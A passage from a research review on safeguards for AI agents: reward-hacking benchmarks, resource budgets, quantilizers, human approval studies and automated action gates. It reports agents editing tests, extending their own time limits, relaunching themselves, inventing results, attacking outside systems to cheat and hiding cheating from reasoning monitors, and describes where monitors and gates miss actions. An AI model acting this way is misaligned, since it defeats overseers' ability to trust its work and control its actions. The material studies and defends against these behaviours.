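|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to nearly zero | Success on the original tasks fell |
| Make the tests read-only | Stopped agents from editing tests, but not other methods | Success recovered |
| Tell the agent to stop and explain if a test is wrong | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on contradictory puzzles, o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant change |
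| Let the agent give up and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, and Claude Opus 4.1 much less | A fairly small loss |
| Harden the whole environment | Fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Success was 82.8% instead of 83.2%, within chance |

The last row comes from Thaman and the rest from Zhong and colleagues. Hiding the tests also prevents honest programmers from using them to find their own mistakes. Programmers can still do this with read-only tests, which worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing the tests.

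Instructions had much less effect on complex work. On tasks from real projects, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. METR tested several wordings in 2025, and Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The original instructions led to reward hacking 80% of the time, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, and no wording brought it below 70%. Instructions may have worked better in ImpossibleBench partly because the strictest ones told the agent to stop and report the problem, which gave it an alternative to cheating.

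An option to give up works the same way, but it passes the work to human oversight. Somebody has to answer these requests, so the option doesn't suit an unattended run like autoresearch's.

In ImpossibleBench, letting models submit repeatedly with feedback raised the average rate of honest success from 80% to 83% and the average rate of cheating from 33% to 38%. This is a small but direct measurement of the trade-off between helping an agent correct its mistakes and helping it find gaps in the checker. It is one reason to limit how often an agent may query a checker.

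Thaman's hardening combined four measures: stricter boundaries around the evaluator, less access to files, explicit verification of each step and randomised intermediate results. The stricter boundaries alone removed 41.5% of exploits, the reduced file access alone removed 36.9%, and neither of the other two removed more than 36.9%. If the four had worked independently, they would have removed at most about 85% together, but they removed 87.7%. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign that the measures were all stopping the same exploits. This is some of the better experimental evidence for combining safeguards, although all four protect a single layer.

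Developers can also train models not to cheat. *Steering RL Training* reports that penalties based on a monitor's verdicts reduced reward hacking even when the monitor was inaccurate. However, inaccurate monitors also made the model worse at programming. In some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Rogero warns that a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning may keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

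### From benchmarks to deployments

Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. Rogero cites an analysis in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and review. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. That is well below the rates in ImpossibleBench, as one would expect when most tasks have an honest solution. At that rate, though, a company running thousands of sessions a day would see dozens of severe cases.

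Benchmark rates also depend on what agents can access. Thaman's environments had no network connection, so agents could not look up answers online. In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a public benchmark. Rogero reports that the model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieving a known answer instead of working one out. New work inside a company has no published answer to retrieve, but it may allow other shortcuts that nobody has thought to look for.

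Nearly all these experiments count false results, but an operator also needs to know how often a check misses a harmful action. An agent that stores test answers produces a useless program but usually does no other damage. Judging models may have different miss rates when an agent deletes records or leaks data, because those actions can be easier to notice than a subtly wrong program.

Most of the experiments also fix the defences in advance and count how many attempts get through. In practice, a block can change what the agent tries next. Rogero describes agents that looked for other commands when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Rogero also describes OpenAI models that attacked outside organisations' systems in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. A stronger check can therefore reduce the cheating it was designed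 to stop while sending the agent towards parts of the system that the check doesn't cover.

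## Theory and experiments on resource budgets

A resource budget limits how much an agent can search, spend or act during a run, so it works even if nobody knows which shortcut the agent will try next.

### Kinds of budget

| Budget | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long a trial or a run lasts | How much the agent does in that time |
| Computation | Processor hours, memory or tokens | Harm that takes little computation |
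| Money | Purchases and the bill for the run | Harm that costs nothing, such as leaking a file |
| Actions | Commands, changes or messages | How serious each one is |
| Checker queries | How often the system sees a score or verdict | Whatever it does between queries |

Operators set these limits for two purposes, which call for different values. One is to cap the damage a run can do. An agent with a $500 spending limit can't lose more than $500 through purchases. The other is to cap optimisation pressure by ending the search before candidates start to score well for the wrong reasons. The right limit for this purpose depends on how well the score measures what the operator wants. A $500 limit may be safe as a cap on losses and still pay for thousands of attempts to fool a test.

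Time is a poor measure of optimisation pressure. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 12 hours and eight graphics processors each to improve published scientific models. Claude Opus 4.6 read its results and launched new rounds for the full 12 hours, while Codex usually committed early to one long script and waited for it to finish. The agents therefore did very different amounts of feedback-guided search under the same time limit. A limit on trials or queries controls optimisation pressure more directly.

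### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers that this model had labelled. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true score.

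The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, but the true score rose to a peak and then fell.

To measure optimisation pressure, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, using natural logarithms:

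KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking the answers by proxy score. Let u be the share of possible answers that score below a given one. Best-of-n picks an answer at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100 this gives 4.605 − 0.99, or about 3.6. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the formula as an upper bound.

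With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gain in true score, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how much the optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly that benefit declines. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

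Suppose that a particular proxy is at its best at n = 100. The best-of-n curve then gives these values:

| Candidates (n) | Divergence | Gain in true score, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 5 million | 14.4 | About 0% |

Setting the budget ten times too high or too low reduces the true score only slightly here, so even a rough limit is useful. The operator can't find the peak in the true score by watching the proxy score, which is still rising at that point, so someone has to measure the true score separately from time to time. The curves describe average quality, so they give no information about rare disasters.

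A divergence limit set for one method doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Adding a divergence penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

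If a proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the proxy still raises the true score, but by less than it raises the proxy score. The fall in the true score therefore requires another kind of error, such as a group of bad answers that the proxy consistently overrates.

### What later work changed

Some newer training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods well. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites a result that the true score inevitably rises and then declines for a broad class of methods that, like best-of-n, select among a model's answers.

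Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the proxy was trained on M comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K passes log M, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Since the divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The attainable gain grows far more slowly, and by the formula going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, the peak true score followed the predicted curve closely, though a model again supplied the preferences.

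Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result that they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information a score may carry about what its designers want, some score and some level of optimisation pressure together do better than acting with no information. Under their conditions, a very capable system that pursues such a score without limit produces a catastrophe. In their example, an agent that runs a power grid is rewarded for few outages and reduces them by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. The theorem shows that a good level of pressure exists, but not what that level is.

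The peak can also come very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a language model during reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The proxy reward rose over the same steps, so an operator who saw only the reward would have had no reason to stop. By the end, accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points lower than before training, although the answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

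### Quantilizers: a limit with a guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which limits optimisation and bounds the expected harm. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

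The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer ignores everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they add to one. It therefore takes no action with a probability above γ(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding over all actions gives:

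expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits expected cost even if nobody knows what the costs are. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the edits experienced engineers make to some training code would leak private data and cost $1 million. One of these edits, chosen at random, has an expected cost of $10. A quantilizer that picks from the best-scoring 1% has an expected cost of at most $1,000, and a chance of at most one in 1,000 of causing a leak. A system that always takes the best-scoring edit has no such limit, because it will cause a leak every time if a leaking edit scores highest.

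A cap on candidates gives a similar guarantee. If best-of-n draws its n candidates from the trusted distribution γ, an action a appears among them, and so can be chosen, with probability at most nγ(a). The expected cost is therefore at most n times that of a single draw from γ. A limit of 100 candidates gives the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1%. Taylor proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score for a given bound.

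The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. The agent's own proposals are easy to sample, but using them as that distribution can be unsafe. If 1% of them exploit flaws in the evaluator and all score higher than the rest, a quantilizer with q = 1% will select only from that 1%.

Repetition weakens the guarantee as well. Over a night of 100 edits, the chance of a leak in the example rises to as much as 10%. If the harm requires two particular edits, choosing each from the top 1% can make it 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Applying the method to whole runs brings the limit back to 100 times, but the operator then needs a trusted distribution of whole runs. An optimisation loop that builds each edit on the last winner has the same problem.

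The essay *When to use quantilization* works out which assumptions favour the method. Quantilization gives the best guarantee when the score may omit large losses but not large gains. If the hidden losses have a known limit, plain optimisation can do better. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitating the trusted distribution has any guarantee. This last case may be common, because many ordinary human actions have large consequences that nobody foresees.

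### Wearing out a held-out test

Each score a system receives on a held-out test gives it information about the test. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the system submits random answers. A typical submission scores 50%, and the best of 100 will score about 54% by luck. The system can do better if it reverses the answers in submissions that scored below half, then takes a majority vote of all the submissions. The vote scores about 60% after 100 submissions and about 79% after 1,000, but the system still gets only half of new questions right.

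The inflation depends on the number of queries relative to the size of the test, so a test ten times as large allows ten times as many queries for the same inflation. One night of autoresearch uses about a hundred queries, which causes little inflation if the held-back text is long. Weeks of parallel runs on the same text could cause much more.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which answers queries without revealing much about the held-out data. For each query, the method compares the candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the system gets back only the training score, which it could have calculated itself. If they differ by more than a threshold, it gets the held-out score with random noise added, and the query counts against a fixed budget. Candidates that generalise well use almost none of this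 budget, and the test ends when it runs out.

In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder method for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the example, with a margin of five percentage points above 50%, 100 random submissions have a better than 90% chance of never changing the reported score, which would leave the majority vote with no useful information. However, the method also gives no useful feedback to a loop that makes real improvements in tiny steps.

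Neither method helps if the agent can read the test. When Zhong, Li and colleagues first gave an agent the original code and data of 12 scientific tasks, it gamed the evaluation on five of them, in some cases by using the test set to guide its choices. They then kept the test data out of the agents' reach, and used a separate agent to do the scoring and a third to audit each run. The auditors flagged no run in the main experiment. The researchers had also repaired the data splits and evaluation scripts, so hiding the test set may not fully explain the improvement.

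### Do longer runs behave worse?

Thaman's experiments included chains of up to seven tasks, each dependent on the one before. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. The length of a chain may therefore matter less than what the added tasks require. Each model attempted only five chains of each length.

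Remembering earlier cheating can make a model more likely to cheat again during a long run. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted detectable shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the answer. They had three models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", though the simpler explanation is that a model that remembers where to find the answer has little need to work it out. Ending the run and clearing the model's memory after the first violation might break the pattern, but they didn't test that.

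Budgets can also be too tight. When Roth and colleagues allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, models generally cheated more. All 13 models cheated more often on Thaman's harder tasks, which had tighter time and memory limits but also larger data sets and other complications. In one of Thaman's runs, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented the results of a machine-learning experiment and cited "time constraints" in its reasoning. A limit too tight for honest work can therefore cause the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Operators can reduce that risk by measuring what honest runs need and letting the agent stop and report that it has run out of budget.

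Some of the effect of length comes from the task itself. Zhao and colleagues measured the worst gaps on large programs, and a smaller budget wouldn't make those programs shorter.

Limiting how much a model reasons before it acts has no simple effect either. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) monitored internal activity linked to reward hacking. More reasoning didn't consistently raise or lower the monitor's readings, or make them better or worse at predicting risky actions. The clearest patterns appeared only in the Qwen family of models. The study therefore uses the reasoning budget to help interpret the monitor and doesn't recommend any setting as safer.

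### Budgets that agents try to change

A limit that the agent can edit is only an instruction. In 2024 Sakana AI reported on The AI Scientist, its system for running experiments and writing papers. When a slow experiment hit a time limit, the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of speeding up the experiment. In another run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. A harmful aim isn't needed to explain either case, because a longer limit is an obvious fix for a program that keeps timing out. More recently, Thaman saw OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero try to change their constraints, especially on harder tasks.

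Enforcing budgets outside the agent's process removes this option. In Podala Narasimha's design for computer clusters, every action passes through a gateway that the agent doesn't control. Operators set budgets for tool calls, tokens, spending and the number of changes in a given period, and the gateway enforces them. The environment that runs the agent's code has its own fixed limits on processing, memory and storage.

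The design also includes circuit breakers, which stop the agent because of a pattern in its actions, often long before a budget runs out. Podala Narasimha's version trips after repeated failed attempts to repair the same object, repeated refusals by the policy checks, or a change that doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. It then hands the problem to a person. This would stop the repair routine that keeps restarting the same service, where each restart is permitted and uses little of the budget. Podala Narasimha expects such loops to be the most likely harm in practice, although the design has no measured results yet.

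Like a proved restriction, an external limit holds only if there is no way around it, such as through another agent or a second account. A hard stop can also cause damage, for instance by leaving a database half converted. The operator needs to decide in advance which operations the system must finish or undo when the budget runs out.

### One cheap action, many small runs

Budgets limit harm well when it grows with the amount of activity, but they fail when a single action is enough to cause it. Setting the number of running copies of a service to zero shuts the service down, yet it takes only one command and almost no computation. An action budget of 100 would allow that command 100 times, and lowering the budget to ten would barely help while making ordinary work harder. Podala Narasimha's design instead relies on restriction and human oversight. It forbids that command and requires a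 person's approval for less drastic changes to live systems.

Small runs can also add up. If 10,000 agents each have a $10 spending limit, together they can spend $100,000. Fifty runs with 100 queries each can query the same held-out test 5,000 times. If the runs share notes, the limit on each one no longer caps how much information about the test it can use.

As with refusals, the operator has to count usage across runs, by placing the limit on the shared account, database or test. But one runaway agent can then use up the allowance the others need.

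## Studies of human oversight

Many of the safeguards described so far end by handing a problem to a person. A circuit breaker trips and alerts an operator, an agent gives up on a task and asks for help, or a rule requires somebody's approval before a change to a live system. The value of these safeguards depends on how well people handle the alerts, requests and approvals.

### Before, during and after

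A person can approve an action before it runs, monitor the agent while it works, or audit the results afterwards. All three need time, information, competence and authority, but in different forms.

| Form | Time | Information | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The agent must be able to wait | What the action will do, and whether the task calls for it | Judging a single action | To refuse it |
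| Monitoring during a run | The person must act before the harm spreads | A live record of actions, with alarms | Recognising trouble from partial evidence | To stop the run without asking anyone |
| Audit afterwards | Hours or days, but the action has already happened | A complete log that the agent can't alter | Working out what happened and why | To reverse changes and withdraw the system |

An audit is enough for the overnight training run, where a person can undo a bad edit, but it comes too late for a leaked file. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring in which software watches the agent and calls for human review only when it detects something. This takes little of a person's time, but the person arrives in the middle of the run and may have minutes to understand hours of work. The reviewer's authority to act matters as much as the information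 they have. In 2026 a software maintainer could reject an agent's code, while an alert at OpenAI did not stop a test. The information may also get worse, because the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out similar requirements as four conditions, all of which a person must meet to reduce risk reliably:

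- **Causal power:** the person has some action available that would prevent the harm.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the system and the situation to choose that action.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on the action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

A broken stop button takes away the overseer's causal power. Watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, which takes away the overseer's self-control. An employer who rewards reviewers for speed may undermine their intentions.

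### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking the evidence. Sterz and colleagues quote a description of it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency is a related problem, in which people check less carefully because the system has rarely been wrong.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed the evidence on people who oversee algorithms, such as judges who consult a risk score before releasing a defendant. The vast majority of the research suggested that people could not reliably do what oversight policies expected of them. People also override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. Sterz and colleagues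 note the irony that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform human experts, and then rely on those experts to catch its mistakes.

Automation bias can also make the failures of different layers correlated. A reviewer who sees that an edit has passed its tests will probably look at it less carefully, even when the tests have missed something. Hiding the test results until the reviewer has reached a verdict should help, though it makes each review slower.

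### When combining people and AI helps

Many experiments compare people working with AI to people or AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

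| Comparison | Average effect of combining (g) |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |
| With the better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| With the better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 (within chance of zero) |

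People generally did better with AI than alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one set of experiments, people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In a bird classification task with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people alone reached 81% accuracy and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

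These results seem discouraging for approval prompts, but they are a stronger warning against letting a person overrule a gate that is better than they are at recognising harm. Approving an agent's action is a decision task, and in more than 95% of the systems studied a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. However, the experiments measured average performance, whereas an approver is there mainly to catch rare harmful actions. The participants could also overturn both correct and wrong answers, whereas an approver who can only refuse may slow the work down but can't let through anything that another layer has blocked.

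Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern with generative AI. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 cases where researchers also tested the AI alone, combinations fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, a design that only three experiments in the earlier analysis used. This finding is exploratory, and experiments that divided the labour may have differed in other ways.

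For the update, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The human authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence for the main pattern.

### What users do with approval prompts

Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command, so their everyday use provides evidence about human oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure shows that users are careless, because if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

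A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

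The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more work from an agent that interrupts them less. But even if the true miss rate were well below the measured 86%, approval prompts would still not look like a strong layer of defence.

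Many users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and some of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users may therefore switch off a layer entirely if it interrupts them too often.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The higher rate suggests that people read plans, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they catch, because a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

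### The automated reviewer

Anthropic built auto mode to replace most of these prompts with an action gate. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. For other actions, a language model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If it flags an action, it reasons further before deciding whether to block it. The gate receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use explanations to persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the gate hands over to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

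| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. The sample had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

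The miss rate also depends heavily on the actions tested. In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the gate missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the miss rate was 81%. Many of the risky changes in that test never reached the gate's language model because they were edits to project files. The agent also learns why the gate blocked an action, and such feedback made gaps much easier to find in the staged search.

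In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it missed. If the testers and auto mode had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were therefore harder than average for the testers too, even though they were not relying on its verdict. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

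Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

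### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose a reviewer receives 400 requests a day, or 2,000 in a working week, and one in 1,000 is harmful. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes more than three hours a day. The reviewer sees about two harmful requests a week, and approving everything unread would be correct for 99.9% of requests. If they catch 13.6% of harmful requests, as the testers did, they stop about one of the eight that arrive each month.

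Now suppose an automatic gate allows most requests and escalates the rest to the reviewer. With the error rates of both stages of auto mode, the gate escalates about eight harmless and 1.7 harmful requests a week. The reviewer has two cases a day instead of 400, and about one in six is harmful. They can spend ten minutes on each and still save about 15 hours a week.

| What reaches the reviewer | Requests per week | Harmful share | Reviewer's assumed catch rate | Harmful actions that get through |
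|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | 86% |
| Requests flagged by both stages | About 10 | 1 in 6 | 90% | 25% |
| Requests flagged by both stages | About 10 | 1 in 6 | 13.6% | 89% |
| Requests flagged by the quick filter | About 172 | 1 in 92 | 90% | 16% |
| Requests flagged by the quick filter | About 172 | 1 in 92 | 50% | 53% |

The error rates come from different sets of actions, and the 90% and 50% figures are assumptions, so the table illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict any real team's results. Selective escalation helps a great deal if the reviewer uses the extra time to investigate. If they keep approving by habit, slightly more harm gets through than before, because they approve most of what the gate flags and never see what it misses.

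Escalation also lets through more harm than blocking every flagged action, which would miss only 17%. A test that counts each escalation as a catch would give that lower figure. But with escalation, harmless work that the gate flags by mistake can still go ahead.

Sending more cases to a human reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer stays alert. The quick filter alone misses fewer harmful actions than both stages together, but it sends the reviewer 34 cases a day, nearly all of them harmless. The reviewer would have to catch at least 80% of the harmful ones to do as well as a reviewer who sees the two cases a day that pass both stages and catches 90% of the harmful ones.

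### Article 14 and Green's objection

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what the system is for. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

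- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

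None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An overnight training run would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that used the same kind of loop to screen job applicants might.

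Article 14 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for, including knowledge of the system and the power to stop it. But it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A company could provide a stop button, warn its staff about automation bias and still give each of them 400 requests a day to review.

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. He argues that such policies can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Agencies then adopt these systems with a false sense of security, and junior staff are blamed for mistakes they had little chance of preventing. Approval prompts carry a similar risk. A log may show that a user approved every command, including the one that deleted a database, although most people in the same position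 would have approved it too.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval of that justification. He doesn't propose removing people or banning algorithms.

### The reply from advocates of better-designed oversight

Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, citing studies in which human operators caught automated systems' errors. They argue that oversight fails when specific conditions are missing, and that designers can often supply them. In one design they describe, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine proceeds alone; otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks this is more accurate than letting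 people choose from all the possible answers. The design also divides the labour between person and machine, which was associated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis.

The overseer's job can also be designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, argues that people oversee a system better when they understand it and find the role meaningful. Motivating work should also make them more likely to want to do it well. A reviewer who handles two serious cases a day seems more likely to be motivated than one who approves 400 routine commands.

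This reply gives good reasons not to treat a 13.6% catch rate as a fixed human limit, but it doesn't explain what would stop an organisation from choosing the cheapest arrangement that complies with the law. Green's demand for evidence would address that, and an operator can get some of this evidence with little effort by planting harmless copies of dangerous requests among the real ones. Very few tests are needed to detect a weak human layer. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous requests has a 99% chance of catching at least 15 out of 20 planted ones, compared with 2% for a reviewer who catches half.

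## Measurements of whether layers fail together

Planting test requests shows how many harmful actions a reviewer misses, but not whether the other layers miss the same ones. To measure that, researchers have to give every layer the same cases, including those another layer would have blocked, and count how many get past every layer. Software engineers first ran this kind of test on a large scale in the 1980s, on programs rather than safeguards.

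### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, the approach that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, separately written versions of a program vote on the answer. The case for it depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

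Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. The expected number of inputs on which three or more would fail was less than one, but there were 704. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed, because they all involved programs from both universities. One program from the University of Virginia and one from the University of California, Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, when chance would have produced about two.

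Some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is zero. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. But a shared mistake doesn't always cause many joint failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases, but this made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

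Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence was false for this one problem, so a system of several versions may be less reliable than usually calculated. They did not conclude that extra versions are useless.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students rejected the result. They called the programming process casual, the 200 acceptance tests inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

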